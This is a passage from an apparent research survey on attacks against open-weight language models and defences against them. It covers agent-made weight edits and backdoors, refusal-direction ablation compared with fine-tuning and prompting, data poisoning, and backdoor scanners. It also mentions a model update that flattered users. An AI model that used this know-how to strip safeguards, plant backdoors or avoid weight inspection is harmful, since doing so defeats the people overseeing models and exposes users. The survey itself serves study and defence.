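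These experiments come closer to a real attack than the digit classifier does, because a company might well download an image-screening model and trust its verdicts. But the targets had only about 1 to 4 billion parameters, and each backdoor produced a fixed answer. The researchers also supplied much of what made the attack work by choosing the targets and objectives, providing editing tools and sample data, and automatically scoring the agents' attempts. An attacker would have to set up something similar, though other people could reuse it once it existed. The paper reports one run for each combination of agent and target, which is too few to tell how often an agent would fail if the run were repeated.

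Agents may also improve attacks in other ways. *Claudini*, a 2026 study of automated research on attacks, found that agents starting from a library of existing attack algorithms could produce better ones, mainly by recombining and adjusting parts of the old ones.

### Agents that inspect weights for tampering

Agents that can find and change mechanisms may also be able to detect changes others have made. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to the weights of one model at a time and asked whether someone had edited it. The agent could not run the model and had no clean copy for comparison. It flagged every model that contained a backdoor and none of the clean ones.

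The perfect score is encouraging, but the completed attacks had produced only seven altered models. An auditor that misses one altered model in ten would still have an almost even chance of catching all seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The editing agents had also tried to preserve the models' ordinary behaviour, but not to hide the edits from someone who inspects the weights. The auditor may do worse against an attacker who expects an inspection.

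Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could detect a hidden behaviour created by training. They gave it pairs of small language models, and had trained one model in each pair to produce gibberish after a particular word. Astra could read the weights as plain text but could not run code. It picked out the poisoned model in all ten attempts when the bad examples had been present throughout training, and in seven out of ten when the researchers had added them afterwards. Random guessing would get at least seven right about one time in six.

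Astra was also tested on adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. It distinguished an adapter with a malicious personality from a harmless one in 23 of 32 cases. That would be unlikely by chance if the cases were independent, but they all came from four adapters. When the malicious adapter contained a backdoor, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one level of reasoning effort and 17 of 32 at a higher one, about what guessing would produce. Across all the tests of poisoned models and adapters, it never identified the trigger word or correctly described the behaviour it set off.

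Two differences could explain why one agent did so well and the other so badly. The successful auditor used statistics about the weights, which are hard to work out by reading thousands of numbers as text. It was also looking for direct edits, which stood out because they affected only a few places, whereas training spreads small changes across the whole model. If the second difference matters most, a backdoor that an agent writes directly into the weights may be easier to find than one made by ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker worried about weight inspection would then have a reason to choose fine-tuning, even though it is the cruder method. Neither study tested the same auditor on both kinds of backdoor, so this remains a guess.

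Detecting an edit also doesn't repair the model. Dabholkar and colleagues tried storing the altered models' weights with less precision, which people sometimes do to remove backdoors. The backdoor survived in some cases, and where it disappeared, the model became much less useful or stopped working altogether.

### A skill that came with general ability

Nobody seems to have trained the agents in these tests specifically to edit other models. Goworek and colleagues compared several generations of general-purpose models and found that the ability had appeared in stages. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed when shown a network's weights, answering "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. By July 2026, Opus 5 could identify 28 of 29 networks. It could also write a Breakout program that scored 580, but its attempt to write the same strategy as weights scored only about 31. Astra, released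 that September, could write strong networks directly.

The researchers think these gains came from further training of existing models, possibly through practice on programming tasks. Their evidence is indirect. Models from the same company split text into tokens exactly the same way before and after the improvement, which suggests the company had not built a new model from scratch. If the researchers are right, a developer could give an agent this skill without intending to, and might not notice until someone tested for it. MIT researchers were the first to report the skill, rather than the companies that made the models.

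The skill is also starting to appear in open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes running one of the original reading tests successfully on a laptop. In the more extensive tests by Goworek and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 27B named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the researchers had shuffled the weights, so it was getting some information from the weights, but not reliably. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger open-weight model, was right in 11 of 12 attempts. Once such models can also edit well, attackers could run them without a filter like the one that interrupted Mythos 5.2.

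These studies all tested general models, which can also write software and discuss most subjects, rather than agents trained only for interpretability. The agents often relied on those other abilities. Astra repaired Qwen partly by writing programs, and Opus 5 rejected the false "cat" feature because it knew enough English to think of "copycat". A narrower agent might lack the knowledge to do either, or it might learn to do both from interpretability research alone.

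## Comparisons with methods that need no knowledge of internals

A person who has downloaded a model's weights can get around its refusals without knowing what any layer or direction does. They can fine-tune the model on a few examples of compliance, dictate the opening words of its reply, or write a misleading prompt. If these methods work as well as editing its internals, then understanding those internals adds little to the danger of releasing the weights.

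### The claim of no new risk

Arditi and colleagues took roughly this view of their own method. In a spring 2024 forum post previewing it, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they wrote that they did not see publication as introducing new risk, because earlier work had already shown that fine-tuning on malicious examples cheaply undoes safety training. They also noted that the base versions of all the models they tested, which had never had safety training, were already public.

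The second reason is weaker. It applies only to models whose developers also publish the base version, and someone usually still has to train that version to answer as an assistant, because a base model just continues a text. Arditi and colleagues were more cautious in the paper that followed. They conceded that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for stripping safeguards from open weights, but maintained that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing them.

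Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* about a method for tracing which parts of a model produce a particular answer. They grant that someone could use such findings to remove the parts that matter for safety, but say that "simpler weight-edit and fine-tuning attacks" already dominate that threat. Their argument suggests that detailed tracing adds little to a crude weight edit. It leaves open whether a crude edit adds anything to fine-tuning, since they group the two together as simpler attacks.

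Both groups made these judgements about their own work in short ethics or impact statements, and neither measured the risk. The case rests mainly on other researchers' work with fine-tuning in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues undid safety training with a small set of harmful examples and found that even harmless examples could weaken it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safeguards from Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model for less than $200 of computing. Unlike editing, fine-tuning can also be used on some closed models, because their developers sell it as a service.

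### Knowledge multiplied by compliance

FAR.AI's toolkit for removing safeguards includes both fine-tuning and refusal-direction ablation, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, applied the two methods to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Ideally they would have asked each model for help with a weapon and had experts check the answer, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be dangerous. They used a substitute:

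effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of right answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in the product of accuracy and compliance before and after someone removes the safeguards.

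On the biology test, accuracy rose from about 55% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. As an illustration, if compliance rose from 4% to 95% at both sizes, the small model's score would rise from 0.02 to 0.52 and the large one's from 0.03 to 0.81. The gap between the original model and the one without safeguards would therefore be 0.50 at the small size and about 0.77 at the large one. The original models' scores hardly differ, so a developer who tests only the safety-trained version of a large model will miss most of the increase. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, reports the same pattern for chemistry.

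The absolute numbers are less reliable than the trend. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones on related subjects, in which case the product overstates the danger.

Removing the safeguards by either method barely changed accuracy, so on this measure an attacker gains nothing by choosing the more sophisticated one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also reports that ablating the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter on this test essentially unchanged, but made refusal less likely when the model had to answer in its own words.

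The methods did differ in how well the models wrote afterwards. Another model rated their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically lowered the rating by 10 to 30 percentage points, less in larger models, while ablation hardly lowered it. This is the study's best evidence that knowledge of internals gives an attacker an advantage. The comparison gives both attackers the weights and uses the same models and tests, but it does not equalise data or computing. In the harmful version, the fine-tuning set had only 51 requests with answers, and a larger or better set might have done less damage. The researchers could run fine-tuning but not ablation on the largest model, so the comparison excludes it.

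### Compliance without competence

A model that stops refusing may still fail at the task. In the experiment that Young cites, *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) measured compliance and task performance separately. It tested three Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on 30 legitimate security tasks such as repairing vulnerable code, 20 general tasks, and 10 misuse requests. The table gives averages over the three models on a scale from 0 to 1. "Unsafe compliance" is the share of misuse requests that drew a reply with procedural content instead of a refusal.

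| Treatment | Security score | Security refusals | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Prompt saying the work is authorised | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Removing a random direction | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Removing one refusal direction | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Removing four refusal directions | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
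| Fine-tuning on harmless general tasks | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction made the models much more willing to help with misuse but only slightly better at security work, because the untreated models refused just 17% of the security tasks (second column). If refusals scored zero, the tasks they attempted averaged 0.46 / 0.83, or about 0.55, and eliminating every refusal could have raised the overall score only to about that level. The rest of the shortfall came from wrong or incomplete answers, which removing refusals does not fix. Fine-tuning on security tasks added some of the missing skill.

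So fine-tuning can add an ability if the attacker has good examples of it, whereas ablation can only unlock one the model already has. This makes fine-tuning more dangerous when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. When the model has the knowledge but refuses to provide it, ablation may be enough, and the accuracy figures for the Llama family suggest that this case becomes more common as models grow.

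The advantage of fine-tuning is probably smaller than the gap between 0.87 and 0.50 suggests. Fine-tuning used 240 worked examples, while 24 contrasting prompts were enough to compute the refusal direction. Most of the scoring relied on rules that match a reply against a rubric, and a model trained on similar tasks may learn what scores well. When Isaac and Gervais ran the repaired code from four tasks against tests, the pass rate was 0.25 for both the original models and those with one direction removed, and 0.50 for those fine-tuned on security tasks, a difference of one task in four.

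The misuse figures are also rough, because each treatment was tested on only 30 replies (ten requests to each of three models). The rates of 0.10, 0.47 and 0.13 therefore correspond to about 3, 14 and 4 replies. The jump to 14 looks real, since a repeat with one of the models gave 0.53. But removing four directions left unsafe compliance about where it started, whereas in the larger experiments described earlier, removing extra directions tended to weaken refusal further. Three very small models and one set of prompts are not enough to explain the difference.

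Counting refusals instead of harmful replies can also change which model looks safer. When Young repeated the comparison of older and newer models using harmful replies, the overall conclusions held but the results for several pairs changed.

### Prompts against steering

Steering has an even cheaper rival, which is to ask. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. They used 500 concepts at each of four places in the models. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the score was the harmonic mean:

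score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5 overall, and an answer with zero points on any one of the three counts scores 0 overall. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing in the concept if doing so makes the text unreadable.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| Steering with a trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
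| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Of the comparisons, this one gives the methods the most equal data. The two middle steering methods and LoRA drew on the same 144 examples per concept, though LoRA used only the half that expressed the concept. Prompting needed no examples, but another language model wrote the prompts. The sparse autoencoders were already trained, and using the examples to pick a better feature did not help (0.157).

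ReFT-r1 acts on the activations along one direction, as ordinary steering does, but finds that direction by training on the desired answers. It did more than twice as well as the difference of averages. So the weak results seem to come more from how people find directions and features than from acting on activations, and the better way of finding them closely resembles fine-tuning.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended sparse autoencoders against some of the criticism. They matched features to topic tags that people had put on forum posts, instead of using automatically written labels, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several sets of topics, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider the risk their method adds insignificant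 compared with that of standard fine-tuning.

However, AxBench is weak evidence about harmful behaviour, because models aren't trained to refuse requests to mention a bridge. A safety-trained model will often refuse a written request for harm, and editing its internals can then work better than prompting. On the 159 harmful requests in the 2024 refusal experiments, jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded 28% to 42% of the time against three Qwen models and less than 1% of the time against three Llama 2 models. An automated attack that rewrites each request succeeded 52% to 58% of the time against the Qwen models and 7.5% to 15% against the Llama 2 models. Removing the refusal direction succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on the Qwen models.

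On the two larger Llama 2 models, the rewriting attack beat the edit when the default system prompt was in place. The edit worked far better without that prompt, but Arditi and colleagues don't report results without it for the other attacks, which might have improved too. The comparison keeps the requests the same but little else. The prompt-based attacks don't need access to the weights, and the rewriting attack has to start again for each request, while a single edit applies to all of them.

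Someone who runs the model themselves can also write the first words of its reply and let it continue. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with one fixed, agreeable opening. On three sets of harmful requests, attack success rose from 5–13% to 10–20%. Ablation raised it to 85–97%. Both methods need the same access, but the researchers put more effort into ablation, trying 96 versions on every request and counting a success if any worked. Even so, the evidence on harmful requests fairly consistently favours editing over prompting.

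### Planting a behaviour through the training data

For backdoors, the crude alternative is to poison the training data. An attacker puts documents on the web, or wherever else a developer collects text, and waits for a model to learn from them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough across the sizes tested. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

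The largest training set contained 260 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents make up about one millionth of that total. Developers train larger models on more text, so the share an attacker needs to poison shrinks as models grow. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

BadEdit, the weight-editing attack described earlier, needed 15 examples and a few minutes of computing. Comparing those 15 examples directly with the poisoner's 250 documents would be misleading, because the attacks require different access and resources, and the studies used different models and behaviours. A poisoner needs neither the weights nor any knowledge of how the model works, and can in principle reach a closed model and everyone who uses it, but must get the documents past the developer's filters and wait for the training run. An editor needs the weights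 and can harm only people who use the altered copy, but can test the result at once.

A fairer comparison for BadEdit is with an attacker who also has the weights and fine-tunes the model on their own poisoned examples, which requires no knowledge of internals either. Editing saves some data and computing compared with fine-tuning. Any advantage in secrecy is doubtful, because there are hints that direct edits may be easier to find in the weights than the diffuse changes left by training.

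### What editing still offers

Editing can be said to add risk because it removes obstacles, even if each is small. For example, fine-tuning away refusals generally requires harmful requests paired with harmful answers, while ablation requires only the requests. But 51 pairs were enough in the toolkit study, so needing the answers stops few people who have decided to remove refusals.

Editing internals can also reduce computing costs. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5, while Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning a model of that size. These are upper limits from separate projects, not a measured comparison. Someone who can afford the hardware to run such a model can afford either sum, so a fortyfold saving would matter more to a person who wanted to process many models or try many variants of an edit.

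Editing also needs no access to the original training process, which is an advantage over poisoning but not over fine-tuning a downloaded model.

Precision is the more interesting advantage, but the evidence for it is mixed. The trivia ratings in the toolkit study clearly favour ablation. But Arditi and colleagues cite earlier fine-tuning attacks that also did little damage to general ability, one of which lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, as ablation did. In the security experiment, removing one direction left general ability intact but allowed far more misuse than fine-tuning on the task did. An edit can therefore spare a model's abilities without being precise about which refusals it removes. That would be a serious fault for a company that wants a more helpful security assistant, but not for a criminal.

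None of these studies gives two attackers the same weights, data, computing and working time and then compares the harm their models do. Common test suites may not provide this comparison soon. *TamperBench* (2026), which collects attacks on safeguards for systematic testing, contains mainly fine-tuning attacks and only one type of attack on internal representations.

Editing may make the most difference where a developer has made fine-tuning hard. Kuo and colleagues tested ablation on a Llama model protected by SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. Ablation, which involves no fine-tuning, succeeded on 73% to 96% of harmful requests, again counting the best of 96 attempts. The argument that editing adds little because fine-tuning is already easy therefore holds only while fine-tuning stays easy, and a developer who blocks harmful fine-tuning has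 to block editing as well.

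## Experiments that use the same knowledge for defence

Knowledge of a model's internals might help defenders at least as much as attackers. A developer who knows how people remove a model's refusals can train the model to resist this, and an inspector who knows what an edit looks like can search for one. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

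### Refusing without the refusal direction

Ablation works because the model has no other reliable way to refuse. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, gave models practice at refusing without the direction. Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. On some of the harmful requests the training program removes the refusal direction from the activations, and the model has to produce the refusal anyway. If p is the probability of removing it, the training minimises

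loss = −p · log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

averaged over the examples. The loss falls as the desired replies become more probable. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the program recomputes it every four steps. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed.

The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, when someone ablates the refusal direction.

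| Model | Original | Same data, no ablation in training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

On Llama 3, extra refusal training alone produced almost no improvement, so the gain came from training with the refusal direction removed. On Gemma, the extra refusal training accounted for more than half of the improvement.

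The defence also helped against attackers who can only send text. Yu and colleagues examined four kinds of prompt attack and found that successful prompts moved a harmful request's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the usual component along that direction, the attacks largely stopped working. Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar shift, but with one string in one small model. ReFAT cut the success of an automated rewriting attack on Llama 3 8B from 29.9% to 11.5% and barely changed the model's general knowledge. This could also help developers of closed models, whose attackers have only prompts. Some prompts still succeeded, often by drawing the model into Italian or slang, which differ from the plain English instructions used to compute the refusal direction.

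Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the wording of refusals instead. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated trace in the activations, which makes the refusal direction easy to find and remove. They therefore fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions and answers plus 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused before and after ablation.

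| Model | Original | With extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 |

After ablation, refusal rates fell by less than 10 percentage points in models with the defence and by 78 to 80 points in those without it. Ablation also did more damage to the defended models. For example, the share of coherent replies fell to 89.1% for the defended Llama 2 7B, while the original model stayed fully coherent. This damage is a further obstacle for an attacker, but it may also inflate the refusal score. The judge model classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview not followed by a refusal could count as a refusal. The experiment also tested only one kind of attack.

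### A wider test of the same defences

Defences tend to look best in the papers that introduce them. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences, including ReFAT and one of its own, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A classifier scored the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1. The table gives selected results for Qwen2.5 7B. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model while disturbing its activations to provoke bad answers.

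| Defence | One direction removed | Several removed | Automated search for an edit | Dictated opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.797 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.608 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.002 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 |

ReFAT offered little protection here and made two of the attacks more effective. Better tuning might have helped, because Yu and colleagues had not tested ReFAT on a Qwen model, and Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence at its default settings. Brugere and colleagues' version of the attack that removes several directions also seems weak. It did far worse on the undefended model than removing one direction, whereas Piras and colleagues had found that removing several worked better on all eight of their models.

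INSEP, the new defence, interferes with the attacker's measurement of the refusal direction. It trains the model so that activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along that direction. The training reduces

separability = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

where each mean and variance refers to the component along the refusal direction. If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, separability is 16/2 = 8. Moving the means to 3.5 and 2.5 reduces it to 0.5. An attacker who removes this direction then removes little of what distinguishes the two groups. Other terms in the training keep the model's refusals and helpful answers as they were, which forces refusal to depend on something the attacker's average doesn't capture.

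INSEP had the best overall score on all eight models, though its inventors ran the comparison. Most of the attacks estimated the direction from prompts much like those used in INSEP's training. Brugere and colleagues also tested INSEP against an attacker who used different prompts, but not against one who used optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model.

Their overall score takes account of usefulness as well as harm. A comparison based on harm alone would have ranked Llama 3.2 1B with LAT first, because its average harm score was only 0.003, even though it refused 86% of harmless requests.

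A related approach plants a decoy, a strong false signal that the attacker mistakes for the refusal direction and removes. Young reports in a survey of such work that decoys cut the success rate of one automated attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. The optimised method in Young's comparison of model releases doesn't look for a direction, so defences that hide or disguise one may be less useful against it.

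The defences also don't stop fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on harmful data for 100 steps. Its harm score reached 0.727 without a defence and ranged from 0.705 to 0.790 with the seven defences. INSEP had held the same model to 0.146 under the most effective edit, an attack that depends on knowledge of the model's internals, but the score rose to 0.717 after fine-tuning, which is a cruder attack.

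### Safeguards against tampering

Circuit breaking is meant to disrupt the computation behind harmful answers instead of strengthening refusal. As *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains, training keeps the activations for harmless examples as they were but pushes those for harmful examples until they are at right angles to their original values. For example, an activation of (3, 4) might become (4, −3), which is at right angles to it because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Later layers that depended on the original direction then receive no signal along it.

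The results vary by model. Circuit breaking made no real difference to ablation on Qwen2.5 7B, as the table shows, but on Llama 3.2 1B it reduced the harm score under the most effective edit from 0.832 to 0.286. Circuit breaking's protection against dangerous biology questions also disappeared quickly when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

Two other safeguards target harmful fine-tuning. TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training, repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the starting weights so that the model would still tend to refuse after the attack. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning ruin a model's general ability. It does this by pushing the weight change that would make harmful answers more likely in the opposite direction to the one that would improve ordinary answers.

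TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will train the model. Kuo and colleagues instead attacked the protected models with ablation and by dictating the start of their replies. The models had complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests in most tests, and these simpler attacks raised compliance to between 16% and 96%, depending on the safeguard, the model and the test. TAR did better than SEAM. On one set of requests, ablation succeeded 26% of the time against TAR and 73% against SEAM. On another set, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for ablation against TAR, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

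These rates are based on the best of up to 96 edits, but ten edits, selected on separate requests, achieved on average 85% of the full success rate. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the safeguards suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in place. They propose adding simulated ablation to the training, which lowered attack success by 10% to 20%.

Fine-tuning also defeats these safeguards when the attacker makes a serious effort. *TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences that include ReFAT, circuit breaking and TAR. The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and counted only results that kept at least 90% of the model's score on a knowledge test. Every model still reached a harm score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the highest harm score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's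 accuracy on the knowledge test from about 45% to about 18% before any attack.

Defences did better against a weak attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, after the researchers tuned it, then reduced the harm score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore prevent some accidental damage or discourage a casual attacker, but no defence in the study withstood the full-strength attack.

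### Finding behaviour that someone has planted

A company that downloads a model wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 and spent several years on this problem. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to inspect a finished model without access to its training data.

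Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights and doesn't require running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has reference models for comparison. In large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

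False alarms are hard to avoid, partly because models develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors on their own. An image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans". Methods developed for image models also often failed on language models, where a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search. Even when an inspector finds a backdoor, nobody yet knows how to remove it completely without harming the model.

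More recently, Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, built a scanner that sorts language models into "clean", "suspicious" and "backdoored". The inspector needs the model's weights but not an unaltered copy, and doesn't have to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, measures unusual activations, and checks whether the replies contain requests for actions such as running a program or downloading a file.

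| Actual state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 models) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 models) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner found four of the five backdoors. It labelled every clean model "suspicious" rather than backdoored or clean, which gives a buyer little to act on. Tanveer also refined the rules using some of these same models, so the scanner would probably do worse on new ones. It might miss a backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase, or one that only makes the model give bad advice.

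When few models contain backdoors, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 80% of these and 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 80 with backdoors and 999 without. A test on 17 clean models cannot distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from zero.

Inspecting a model is far easier with an unaltered copy to compare it to. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. The altered model still predicted the same next token as the original at every position in eight test passages, but comparing their weights revealed both places Tanveer had changed. The same comparison failed to distinguish a harmless fine-tuned model from a backdoored one, because both differed markedly from the original. This limits the method's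 practical value, because someone with a trusted original can often just use that, and usually needs the altered copy only when it contains legitimate fine-tuning.

In an earlier experiment, the agent flagged all seven altered image models without having an unaltered copy. Better results without one therefore seem possible, at least for edits that nobody has tried to hide.

### Leaving the knowledge out

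A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information, rather than protect its refusal to share it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, about 8% of the main training documents. A milder filter first had a classifier check some of these documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

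O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with harmless questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, spread over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models protected by methods such as circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

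Ablation can't restore the missing knowledge either, because it only unlocks what the weights already hold. A ROME-style edit can add a fact, but the editor has to supply it, so anyone who could write a whole field of dangerous biology into a model this way would already know the field.

Later training is different because the training text contains the missing knowledge. The attacker has to collect that text and pay for the computing, which is much harder than removing a refusal, but possible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) state in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They also leave open whether a model might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones that passed the filter.

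An easier way around filtering is to put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models abstracts of biology papers and asked questions about them, and the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

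Casper and colleagues report that filtering gives lasting results for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for narrow scientific topics. The filtering method may also matter, since one version didn't work on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. Comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit a model's ability to hack, because attack and defence overlap so much in computer security. Removing everything useful to an attacker would probably also remove much that a defender needs. The biology result therefore gives little reason to expect the same protection against cyberattacks.

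Filtering gave the best protection against fine-tuning in these experiments, and it requires no understanding of what happens inside a model.

### Preparing before release

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can correct mistakes after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. The company can publish a safer version, but the copies people have already downloaded remain in use.

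Defenders of open-weight models have to anticipate attacks that don't yet exist, while attackers can study the finished defence for as long as they need. Circuit breaking appeared in 2024 and withstood the removal of a single refusal direction in earlier tests, but Brugere and colleagues report that a later method, which removes several directions, broke it. A developer who had relied on circuit breaking could not have added protection to copies already downloaded.

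The attacker also needs only one method that works. In the results for Qwen2.5 7B, the four harm scores for LAT average about 0.42, but an attacker would choose the automated search and reach 0.86, slightly more than without any defence. INSEP does better, with a worst score of 0.17, but only if the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model.

Knowledge of internals has so far helped attackers of open-weight models more than defenders, mainly because a defence has to block every method of attack, and crude methods still work. Defenders of closed models are probably in a better position. Outsiders can't edit the weights, the developer can add filters and retrain the model when a new attack appears, and training such as ReFAT can make the model more resistant to prompt-based attacks. These advantages depend on keeping the weights secure, and they don't protect against anyone who already has white-box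 access.

Developers of open-weight models can gain some of the same advantages by delaying the full release. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, with limited access at first, so developers can watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards while that is still possible.

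## What has been observed in released models and services

Anyone can download thousands of language models with their refusals removed, most of them from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Each upload has its own page, called a repository. Researchers usually count these pages because they cannot see what people do with the files after downloading them.

### How many modified models there are

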